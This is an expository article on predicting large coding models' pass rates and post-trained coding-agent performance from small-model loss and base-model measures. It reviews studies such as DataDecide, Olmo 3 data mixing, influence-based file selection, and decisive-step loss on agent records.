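Training a large model on every candidate dataset would take too much compute, so developers use small runs. They train a small model on each dataset and use the best-performing dataset for the large run, or they fit a curve to several small runs and extend it to the size of the large model. Very small models solve almost no coding problems, so their pass rates contain little information. Loss on reference solutions can still distinguish these models, but this helps only if the dataset that gives lower loss in small runs also produces the large model that passes more tests.

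### Ranking 25 corpora with small models

To find out how often small runs would lead them to the right dataset, researchers also have to train larger models on the datasets that did worse in the small runs. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DataDecide* for 25 corpora, which they call data recipes. Some are well-known web collections, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others are variants made by leaving out a source, filtering more strictly or mixing two collections. They trained models of 14 sizes on each recipe, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, at 100 tokens per parameter. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 1,050 models.

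The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. For each pair, the recipe with the better small model is the predicted winner, and the prediction is right if that recipe also has the better one-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of right predictions:

decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs

Random guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50%. Without ties, decision accuracy is a rescaled Kendall's coefficient, so 80% corresponds to a coefficient of 0.6.

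Comparing models with 150 million parameters was enough to identify the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, as measured by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model.

### Likelihood in the small runs, pass rate in the large ones

For code, Magnusson and colleagues ranked the one-billion-parameter models by their pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP. When they ranked the small models the same way, decision accuracy was "trivial", or close to a coin toss. They report that it rose to about 80% when they ranked the small models by the likelihood of the correct answer instead, even with as little as 0.01% of the larger model's compute, which is roughly enough to train a model with 10 million parameters on a billion tokens.

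Their likelihood measure is closely related to the reference-solution loss, but it averages the length-normalised probabilities of the correct answers, whereas the loss averages their logarithms. The two measures can rank models differently if one model does very well on a few problems and badly on the rest.

Heineman and colleagues used the same collection of models to compare pass rate with the bits per byte (BPB) of reference answers. In each comparison, they scored the small and large models with the same measure, so their BPB result shows how well the BPB of small models predicts the BPB of large ones. The first two rows of the table are their results for models with 150 million parameters, and the last row is the *DataDecide* result.

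| Score in the small runs | Score in the 1B runs | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Pass rate | 74% | 68% |
| BPB | BPB | 96% | 95% |
| Likelihood | Pass rate | about 80% | about 80% |

For a developer who wants working programs, the 80% figure is more relevant than the 95%. The gap may exist partly because some recipes lower the loss on reference solutions without helping the model write correct programs. The larger models' pass rates are also noisy, so in some of the apparent mistakes, the recipe chosen using the small models may have been better but scored lower by chance.

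This gap was large on two mathematics benchmarks in Magnusson and colleagues' study. Decision accuracy stayed near chance when they ranked the large models by correct answers, whichever measure they used for the small models, but exceeded 80% when they ranked both small and large models by likelihood. High decision accuracy with BPB at both scales therefore does not guarantee that the chosen data will improve test results.

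The advantage of likelihood over accuracy also depends on the size of the small runs. On five of the ten multiple-choice tests, likelihood was the better guide at small sizes, but its decision accuracy hardly improved with more compute and sometimes fell. Accuracy tended to become the better guide once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target model's compute.

These experiments varied only the data. Using BPB to choose a training objective is riskier. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, models trained to predict several symbols at once often wrote better code but had worse BPB.

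### Does the corpus contain code at all?

Many of the 300 decisions may have been easy because only one of the two recipes included a dedicated source of code. Judging by the recipe descriptions, seven of the 25 have such a source, and the other 18 are web text or mixtures with the code removed, which makes 126 pairs of this kind. If the small models ranked all 126 correctly, they needed to rank only 114 of the remaining 174 correctly, or 66%, to reach 80% overall.

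By the same calculation, the 74% accuracy of pass rate on HumanEval would fall to 56% on the remaining pairs, and the 68% on MBPP would fall to 45%. Pass rates in small runs may therefore show only whether a corpus contains code. BPB would still be right on about 93% of the remaining pairs. Neither paper breaks its results down this way, and the assumption that the corpus with code always wins may be too strong. But choosing between two ways of filtering the same GitHub files is harder than the average comparison in these experiments, so a developer shouldn't expect the average accuracy.

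Another limit of the *DataDecide* experiments is that their target model is small. One-billion-parameter models trained on general text solve few coding problems, mostly the easiest ones. A dataset that helps with these problems may not be the best one for a model that can write longer programs. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 1,500 times as much compute as pretraining the largest *DataDecide* model. All the *DataDecide* models also had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the experiments can't show whether the ranking of recipes changes when a small model trains for much longer.

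### How the Olmo 3 developers chose their code

*Olmo 3* describes using BPB to set the proportions of sources in the model's pretraining data. The team trained many models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, using a different mixture of sources for each model. They measured BPB on each benchmark's reference answers and fitted a regression to predict it from the proportions of the sources. Then they searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average BPB, subject to a limit on how often any source could repeat.

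They fixed code at a quarter of the data and searched only over the mix of programming languages. The resulting mix had more Python and less Java and Markdown than the original collection, and it modestly improved BPB on all but two of the coding benchmarks.

They also tested whole data mixtures on one-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Three of the mixtures were each optimised for a single kind of task. The figures are in bits per byte (BPB), so lower is better.

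| Data mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Optimised for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Optimised for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Optimised for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Optimised for all three | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

The 30-million-parameter models predicted well which mixture would have the lowest BPB in a model more than thirty times as large. The table contains no pass rates, because models of this size were still too weak to show improvement on execution-based benchmarks. The developers checked that BPB and the harder benchmarks rank models similarly. But they didn't train a large model on the original proportions, so the gain in pass rate from the new mixture is unknown.

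After pretraining, the models were good enough at coding for the developers to compare datasets by running the code the models wrote. They continued training a model on an even mixture of web text and the candidate data. Before this stage, the model passed 21.5% of HumanEval and 27.1% of MBPP. With 10 billion tokens of SwallowCode, a collection of Python files rewritten by a language model, it passed 31.8% and 34.7%. With the same number of tokens of CraneCode, the developers' own version, it passed 26.5% and 34.9%. SwallowCode led by about 5 points on HumanEval, but the two datasets were nearly tied on MBPP, so pass rates don't always show which dataset is better either.

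Running code at this scale takes a lot of infrastructure. The team executed 17.2 million generated programs over the project, up to 1,500 at a time.

### Forecasting a pass rate

A ranking doesn't tell developers how good the large model will be. For that they need a forecast. An early one for code is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which predicted HumanEval results from models that used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast used the relation

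−mean of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is the training compute, α and k are fitted constants, and the mean runs over problems. The left side is an average loss in which any passing program counts, not just the reference. The method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI shows an accurate forecast for one group and reports that the other forecasts were nearly as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. These forecasts predicted in advance how well generated code would perform when executed, but they covered only one model, trained on undisclosed data, and excluded the hardest problems.

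A two-step forecast avoids the need for small models that solve problems. The first step predicts the loss on correct answers from compute, using a power law, and the second converts that loss into a score, using a sigmoid:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

score(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

E is the loss that remains however much compute the model gets, and b and a + b are the lowest and highest possible scores. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them. k sets the steepness of the curve and is negative here because scores rise as the loss falls.

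Magnusson and colleagues fitted the power law only to finished models, because loss in the middle of a run also depends on the learning-rate schedule. They fitted the sigmoid to intermediate checkpoints as well, which assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same score before and after the learning rate decays.

In their multiple-choice tests, the two-step forecast, which used loss as an intermediate step, was off by an average of 6.5% of the one-billion-parameter model's score. Predicting the score directly from compute was off by 43%. Yet none of the eight forecasting methods they tried picked the better recipe more reliably than ranking models of a single size, given the same compute. In principle, forecasting has an advantage when one recipe starts out behind another and overtakes it as models grow, but the fitted curves were apparently not accurate enough for this to help.

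### Why small errors in the loss matter

Under a sigmoid with a = 1, b = 0, k = −20 and L₀ = 0.40 BPB, a large model with a loss of 0.40 BPB has a pass rate of 50%. A loss forecast of 0.42 BPB is only 5% too high, but it lowers the predicted pass rate to 40%.

The ceiling of the curve is even harder to determine from small runs. A second sigmoid with a ceiling of 50% and L₀ = 0.435 is almost the same as the first where small models lie:

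| Loss (BPB) | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.55 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 33% |

An ordinary benchmark run on the small models could not distinguish the two curves, but their forecasts for the large model differ by 17 points. As one remedy, Magnusson and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and a perfect score, which anchors the upper end of the curve. This lowered their average error from 6.5% to 6.0%.

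### Forecast errors on coding benchmarks

Heineman and colleagues used the two-step method to forecast the coding results of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. In one comparison they used only models with up to about a billion parameters. The errors are percentages of the true value. The last column comes from another set of fits in the same paper.

| Benchmark | Error for BPB | Error for pass rate | Pass rate, other fits |
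|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.9% | 9.2% | 24.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 7.1% | 29.7% | 3.9% |
| MBPP | 1.0% | 23.6% | 11.6% |
| MBPP+ | 8.9% | 39.5% | 33.1% |

The percentage errors for BPB and pass rate aren't comparable, even though BPB's lower figure makes it look easier to forecast. In the example above, a 5% error in the loss became a 20% error in the pass rate, so a 7.9% error in BPB could be worse for a developer than a 9.2% error in the pass rate.

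The pass-rate results vary too much to trust any single figure. HumanEval and HumanEval+ have the same problems, yet each of the two sets of fits did far better on a different one. The 3.9% error on HumanEval+ is smaller than the model's normal 4.5% fluctuation between late checkpoints, and Heineman and colleagues argue that errors below that level are possible only by chance. The 24% error on HumanEval is equivalent to 7.7 percentage points for a model that passed about 32% of the problems.

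Across 30 tasks, those whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65. Averaging each small model's last five checkpoints can reduce this noise with little extra compute. For code, averaging lowered the forecast error on MBPP from 2.6 to 1.8 points but raised it on HumanEval from 7.7 to 8.9.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled earlier results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using a different validation corpus, could change the trend. Their analysis isn't specific to code, but it is a reason to treat the GPT-4 forecast as a success under favourable conditions rather than the usual outcome.

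### Choosing individual files by their influence

Small runs compare whole datasets, but Xing and colleagues use influence scores to rank individual files by how much one training step on each lowers the loss on reference solutions. Further training on the higher-scoring half of their 20,000 files generally gave better results than training on the lower-scoring half. The paper shows the benchmark results only as curves with ranges, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

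This test didn't include 10,000 randomly chosen files for comparison, so it can't show whether the high-scoring files were unusually good or the low-scoring ones unusually bad. The second explanation is plausible because, in another of the paper's results, files that looked harmful at one checkpoint were more likely to look harmful at others than helpful-looking files were to keep looking helpful. If it is correct, influence scores would be useful for removing bad files but not for identifying especially good ones.

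The validation problems also came from the benchmarks used for the final scores, so the result doesn't show that the method would improve performance on new problems.

Scoring every file in a full corpus would take far too much compute, because each file requires a training step and a pass over the validation set. Xing and colleagues therefore trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on 20,000 scored files to predict a file's influence from its text. They used its predictions to choose the next 20 billion tokens of training data, scored a new sample of files with the updated code model, and repeated the process up to 100 billion tokens.

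This experiment did include random selection, and choosing files by predicted score did not clearly beat it. The predictions had a rank correlation of at most 0.16 with the true influence scores, and training RoBERTa on 80,000 scored files instead of 20,000 made almost no difference. If the relation between predicted and true scores is roughly linear, choosing files by predicted score gives only about a sixth of the improvement in influence that choosing them by true score would, whatever share of the files a developer keeps.

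This failure is consistent with the *DataDecide* results. *DataDecide* trained small language models on whole corpora to find which corpus was better. RoBERTa had to predict the effect of a single file from its text, with no training run on code to measure. The effect of one file is tiny and depends on the task and the stage of training, whereas differences between corpora add up over billions of tokens.

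Xing and colleagues also compared influence with two common filters, the model's own perplexity on a file and GPT-4o's rating of the file's educational value. Neither filter separated high-influence files from low-influence ones. Xing and colleagues conclude that these filters are ineffective for code, which is too strong. They showed that the methods select different files, but they didn't train models on the filtered data and compare pass rates to see which selection produces better programs.

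### Fitting the data to the wording of the solutions

Selecting data by reference-solution loss favours files that resemble the solutions in any respect, including variable names, comments and layout. This adds some error to ordinary comparisons between models, but the error is more serious in data selection, because a search through thousands of files or mixtures tends to pick those whose low loss comes partly from these superficial similarities.

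If style and useful content contributed equally and independently to the differences in influence between files, about half of the selected files' advantage would come from style. The loss would fall as predicted, but only part of the improvement would help the model pass tests.

The risk is greatest when all the solutions come from one source. CodeLlama-34B generated all the solutions to the HumanEval problems that Xing and colleagues used, and the Olmo 3 developers used OpenAI's o4-mini to generate solutions for languages that had no published ones. Data that resembles these models' output would get better scores, even if human solutions to the same problems look quite different.

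Developers could check for this by rewriting the solutions with different names and structure, confirming that they still pass the tests, and ranking the candidate datasets again. If the order changes, the first ranking depended partly on wording. Using several solutions per problem from different authors would reduce the effect but multiply the compute needed to measure the loss.

A benchmark that plays no part in the selection gives a more direct test. The Olmo 3 developers set aside one coding benchmark, LBPP, until release. *Olmo 3* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.1% on it, against 5.8% for Marin 8B and 7.1% for Apertus 8B, two other models with public training data. The model's lead therefore extended beyond the benchmarks that guided its development. But much of that lead probably comes from the later training stage, which included coding problems and instruction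 data, so the result can't show how much choosing pretraining data by BPB contributed.

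## Predicting coding agents from the loss of base models

In most of the tests so far, a model writes a single function or query. Developers increasingly judge coding models as agents, which work in a repository over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code until they submit a fix. A program called a harness runs the model's commands and returns the output. Models learn to work this way mostly in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Post-training takes a lot of compute, so developers want to know beforehand which base model will make the best agent.

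Yu and colleagues tried the obvious test of running six base models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved no tasks. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20.2%, although its post-trained version ranks only fourth among the six.

A base model that can fix bugs may still score zero here, because base models often fail to write commands in the form a harness accepts. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted the harness to the models. Another model writes the first three steps of a plain-text log, and the base model continues it, using Markdown for reasoning and XML tags for commands. On 100 of the tasks, the Qwen model solved 33% in this format, but only 4.3% when it had to write each step in the stricter JSON format. On the full benchmark, six base models solved between 7% and 38%. The five models that had scored zero were not among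 the six, so it is unknown how much the new format would help them.

Loss avoids much of this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything. But the evaluator still has to choose a text where the loss predicts how well future agents will perform.

### Short coding tests and future agents

Yu and colleagues compared the scores of ten public base models on existing coding tests with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions, which ranged from 38.8% to 80.6%.

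| Test of the base model | Rank correlation with the agent's score |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.394 |
| MBPP | 0.091 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's input | 0.394 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.455 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 0.758 |
| RepoBench | 0.830 |

In RepoBench, the best predictor, the model predicts the next line of a file, given code from other files in the repository. RepoBench scores the prediction by comparing it with the real line, without running the code.

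With only ten models, the coefficient for HumanEval isn't distinguishable from zero, so it doesn't show that a better HumanEval score leads to a worse agent. Yu and colleagues suggest that the scores on short tests are too close together to separate the models. MBPP scores, for example, ranged only from 67.2% to 86.0%. But a narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because RepoBench scores were even closer together, from 73.2% to 82.8%. Pretraining data that resembles HumanEval problems may be another reason, because it can raise the HumanEval score without making a model better at working in a repository.

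An earlier paper, *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), similarly found only a weak correlation between base models' scores on EvalPlus, which averages the stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. General knowledge scores did not predict performance any better, as six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

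This limits the usefulness of the close relation between loss and HumanEval scores. Even a loss that tracks HumanEval perfectly during pretraining could be useless for choosing an agent's base model.

### The decisive step

Yu and colleagues instead measure the loss of base models on records of successful agents, which include everything an agent wrote and every output it got back. Much of that text has little to do with solving the task, so they look for the step that made the tests pass.

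Let C be the steps at which the agent changed code, and P_T the combined changes up to step T. V is 1 if the repository passes the task's tests with those changes and 0 if it doesn't. The decisive step is

T* = min { T in C : V(P_T) = 1 }

Suppose an issue reports that a program rejects dates with a one-digit month. An agent might proceed as follows:

1. It searches the repository for the date parser.
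2. It reads the file.
3. It writes a short script that reproduces the error.
4. It changes the parser to accept one-digit months.
5. It runs the tests, which still fail because another function requires every date to have ten characters.
6. It removes that requirement.
7. It adds a comment.
8. It submits the fix.

The agent changes code in steps 3, 4, 6 and 7. The evaluator starts from a fresh copy of the repository, replays the agent's changes up to each of these steps, and runs the tests. The tests fail after steps 3 and 4 and pass after step 6, so step 6 is decisive. The evaluator then gives the base model steps 1 to 5 as context and measures how well it handles step 6.

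The edit in step 6 would not work without the change made in step 4. By step 6, the agent has also found the right files and seen why the tests fail. Measures taken at the decisive step therefore mostly test whether a base model can finish a repair, not whether it could have found the problem.

To save test runs, Yu and colleagues use binary search to find the decisive code-changing step. They first confirm that the tests pass at the end, then repeatedly halve the range in which the step must lie. This assumes that the tests keep passing once they have passed. If an agent breaks its own fix and repairs it later, the search may find the repair instead of the original fix.

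### Three measures from the same point

The records come from three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The main results use their records on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks written from scratch in several languages.

The first measure is the bits per byte (BPB) of the decisive action, a reference-solution loss with the task and the agent's earlier steps as context. The action includes any explanation the agent wrote alongside its edit, so the measure covers prose as well as code.

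The second is a multiple-choice test. It shows the base model the same context and four possible actions. One is the decisive action, and the other three are other models' attempts that failed the tests. The model can write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it picks a letter. Each question appears four times with the options in different positions, so a preference for any one letter cancels out. On 756 questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 29% to 51%, compared with 25% for guessing.

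For the third measure, the base model takes over from the agent at the decisive step and has up to three steps to finish the repair. Any change that passes the tests counts as a success. Yu and colleagues sampled up to 32 continuations for each of 120 tasks. With 32 samples per task, the weakest model solved 2.5% of the tasks and the strongest solved 45.8%.

| Measure | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
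|---|---|---|---|
| BPB of the decisive action | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.833 |
| Multiple choice | 0.867 | 0.927 | 0.796 |
| Pass@32 from the decisive step | 0.951 | 0.945 | 0.930 |

These are rank correlations with the scores of the post-trained models. All three measures rank the models more accurately on SWE-bench Verified than any of the short tests did. Only pass@32 does about as well on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The measures are based on the idea of coverage, which is that post-training can build only on behaviour to which the base model already gives some probability.

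BPB can rank the models well even though they would almost never reproduce the recorded action exactly. On records from SWE-bench Pro, another set of repository tasks, the Qwen model had a BPB of 0.092. A 500-byte action would then have a total loss of 46 bits, which means the model has about a 1 in 70 trillion chance of writing exactly the same text. The model still found a working fix within 32 attempts 46.9% of the time on tasks from the same benchmark, because many other edits also pass.

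Pass@32 is the most direct of the three measures, but it still partly reflects how well a model follows the format. Many base models continued the transcript, inventing tool output, instead of issuing a command. Yu and colleagues reduced this by writing the opening characters of the command for the model. In a trial on eight tasks, the share of outputs that the harness could read rose from 27% to only 50%.

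The measure also requires thousands of agent runs per model, and technical faults can look like failed repairs. One model scored zero while the server was overloaded and 34.7% when Yu and colleagues reran it. Once the records exist, computing BPB takes a single pass over each one.

### Which parts of a record to score

Averaging BPB over all of an agent's steps instead of only the decisive one lowers the rank correlation from 0.964 to 0.915. The all-steps average puts Nemotron 3 Ultra above DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B above Kimi K2, and using only the decisive step corrects both orderings. However, Kimi K2's post-trained version leads Qwen's by only 2.1 points, and the Pearson coefficient hardly changes, from 0.960 to 0.965. This is therefore weak evidence that the decisive step contains more information than the rest of the record, and loss over the whole record already predicts the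 agents' scores well.

The rank correlation also fell when the average included the tokens that wrap a command in the harness's format, which are mostly brackets, quotation marks and fixed field names. It fell on all three sets of records, and most of all on those from SWE-bench Verified. Agents often solve these tasks early, so few commands in that format precede the decisive step, and the base model assigns the formatting a low probability. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, also exclude this formatting, because they found that it otherwise dominates the score.

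Plain loss fails most clearly on the multiple-choice questions. An evaluator can measure the BPB of each of the four actions separately and choose the action with the lowest, or show the model all four together. Accuracy under the first method has a rank correlation of only 0.665 with the agents' scores, compared with 0.867 under the second. On questions built from SWE-bench Verified, the correlations are 0.578 and 0.903.

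Choosing an option by its BPB barely beats guessing, and all ten models score between 26% and 28%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, gets 28% of the questions right by BPB but 50% when it can compare the options. The few characters that separate a working edit from a broken one can change BPB much less than wording, names and length do.

BPB can rank ten models well on a set of correct actions without indicating which actions are correct. When several models score the same text, its style and length are the same for all of them, so the differences in BPB mostly reflect how well each model predicts this kind of text. When one model scores different actions for the same question, style and length vary and can also affect BPB. A useful control would be to rank the models by their BPB on the failed actions. If that ranking predicted the agents' scores equally well, it would matter little whether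 the actions used to measure BPB solve the task.

### How much ten models can show

Across ten models, BPB's rank correlation of 0.964 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.85 to 0.99. RepoBench, the best existing test, has a correlation of 0.830, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.96. The intervals overlap, so BPB's lead could be partly due to chance. Yu and colleagues give no intervals and treat the coefficients as indicative.

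The ten models also come from several laboratories, each with its own post-training. A laboratory with more compute and better data is likely to produce both a better base model and better post-training. The correlation could then be high even if the base model contributed less to the final score than it appears to.

To separate the two, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models the same fine-tuning, on 16.8 billion tokens. Nemotron 3 Nano then solved 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron 3 Super 53.1% and Qwen3.5-35B 61.2%. All three measures predicted this order when built from SWE-bench Pro records, but a random order would be right one time in six. With DeepSWE records, which gave the best results across the ten models, BPB and multiple choice each put one pair in the wrong order.

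Several design choices were also tested only on these ten models. They include scoring only the decisive step, excluding the format tokens, letting the model reason and choosing the number of samples. Any of these choices may work less well on other models.

The choice of records also matters. With records from SWE-bench Pro, the rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified scores stays at 0.96 for BPB but drops to 0.83 for pass@32 and 0.61 for multiple choice. Taking more samples does not always improve pass@K as a predictor. With records from SWE-bench Verified, its rank correlation is 0.988 at 8 and 16 samples but 0.906 at 32, partly because the strongest models by then solve more than 80% of the tasks and are hard to tell apart.

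Current frontier models wrote the recorded actions, so BPB also favours base models pretrained on a lot of text from such models, as it does with other model-written reference solutions. Comparing BPB separately on the records from each of the three frontier models would show how much this affects the ranking.

### Questions made from agent records

APTBench also starts from successful work by agents and people, but turns it into questions that a base model can answer. Its software part has 3,727 questions. In some, the model must give the next command, which has to match the recorded one exactly. In others, it chooses among several plans, bug locations or patches. A second part, with 2,255 questions, covers research on the web. Qin, Xi and colleagues report that scores on both parts correlate much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified than scores on MMLU, EvalPlus or grade-school math do.

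Yu and colleagues checked all 1,682 questions in four components of the software part and judged 43.2% of them invalid, because the marked answer was wrong or another option was equally right. One question had two identical options, only one of which counted as correct. In the worst component, on errors during installation, 90.5% of questions were invalid. The audit relied on automated review and came from a team proposing a rival measure, so the exact share of invalid questions is less certain than their presence.

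APTBench still ranked the same ten models well. Its rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.879 for the software questions and 0.903 for the web research questions. One component reached 0.988, higher than any measure built from DeepSWE. That component scores word overlap between a model's answers and reference answers to research questions in Chinese.

That component has nothing to do with repairing code. Its coefficient is the highest of the 21 that Yu and colleagues calculated for APTBench, so luck probably contributed to its size. The result still suggests that the ten models differ so much in general ability that many unrelated tests can put them roughly in order. To find out whether the decisive step reveals something specific to coding agents, researchers would have to compare base models with similar general ability.

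*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) applies a related method, RuDE, outside coding. The base model has to choose the better of two answers. One answer meets every item on a list of criteria, and the other is about the same length but deliberately breaks some of them. The tasks cover medicine, law and finance, creative writing, and following complex instructions. Across 16 base models, accuracy at choosing the better answer had a Pearson correlation above 0.90 with the scores of the post-trained versions.

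Li and colleagues also trained three of the models with reinforcement learning on medical questions. Qwen3-4B finished ahead of the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B, as its RuDE score had predicted and size alone would not have.

Some of the RuDE scores are suspiciously low, however. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% over thousands of pairs, while guessing between two answers gives 50%. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer, in which case the score partly measures whether a base model can follow the test's format. RuDE's labels also come from a language model that checked the criteria, whereas Yu and colleagues ran tests. RuDE therefore supports the general idea that a base model's choices predict its performance after post-training, but it provides no evidence about code.

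### Choosing between versions of one model

Developers more often choose between versions of their own model than between models from ten laboratories, and those versions are much closer in ability. The scores of Yu and colleagues' ten agents lie about 3.3 points from the best-fit straight line relating them to BPB. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing models 40 points apart, but it can hide the entire effect of a better data mixture.

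Singhal and colleagues, including several members of the same NVIDIA team, ran into this problem while working on midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Their midtraining data was mostly repositories, code changes and other long documents, with a small share of agent records. They tracked a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model's BPB on decisive actions from DeepSWE, then fine-tuned each version in the same way and ran it as an agent.

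| Midtraining tokens | BPB of decisive actions | BPB of held-out repositories | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | 0.238 | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.144 | 0.228 | 64.1% | 57.4% |
| 500 billion | 0.140 | 0.217 | 64.5% | 62.8% |

Both losses and both scores improved at each stage, but not in proportion. Most of the drop in decisive-action BPB and most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came in the first 100 billion tokens. Most of the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual came later, when decisive-action BPB had almost stopped falling but the loss on held-out repositories was still falling. These are single runs on noisy benchmarks, so they can't establish which loss better predicts the scores.

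Singhal and colleagues concluded that none of their measures on base models, including the BPB of decisive actions, tracked the results closely enough to choose between recipes. Midtraining on agent records also lowers BPB on such records, perhaps partly because the model learns their style.

Loss did predict later results in a simpler comparison. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with three different amounts of compute. After fine-tuning, versions with lower loss earned higher rewards in a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps. But the three versions followed the same recipe and differed in how long they trained, so the amount of training could explain both the lower loss and the higher rewards.

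Another way to compare versions of a base model is to run them in an adapted harness. Qin, Huang and colleagues did this at nine points in the pretraining of their 30-billion-parameter model. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.2% to 27.3% during the stage that introduced agent records and longer documents. It also rose by 2.2 points over the last third of general pretraining, when the average of their conventional benchmarks rose by only 0.25 points. They didn't report loss alongside these scores, so it's unclear whether loss would have revealed the same progress with less computation.

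Singhal and colleagues chose a short fine-tune instead. They trained every candidate on the same 33 billion tokens of agent data, about a third of the full amount, and ran the resulting agents. This takes far more compute than measuring loss, and it can still wrongly predict the effect of the full fine-tune. For a larger Nemotron model, 280 billion tokens of midtraining raised the SWE-bench Multilingual score by 1.5 points after the short fine-tune but lowered it by 1.1 points after the full one.
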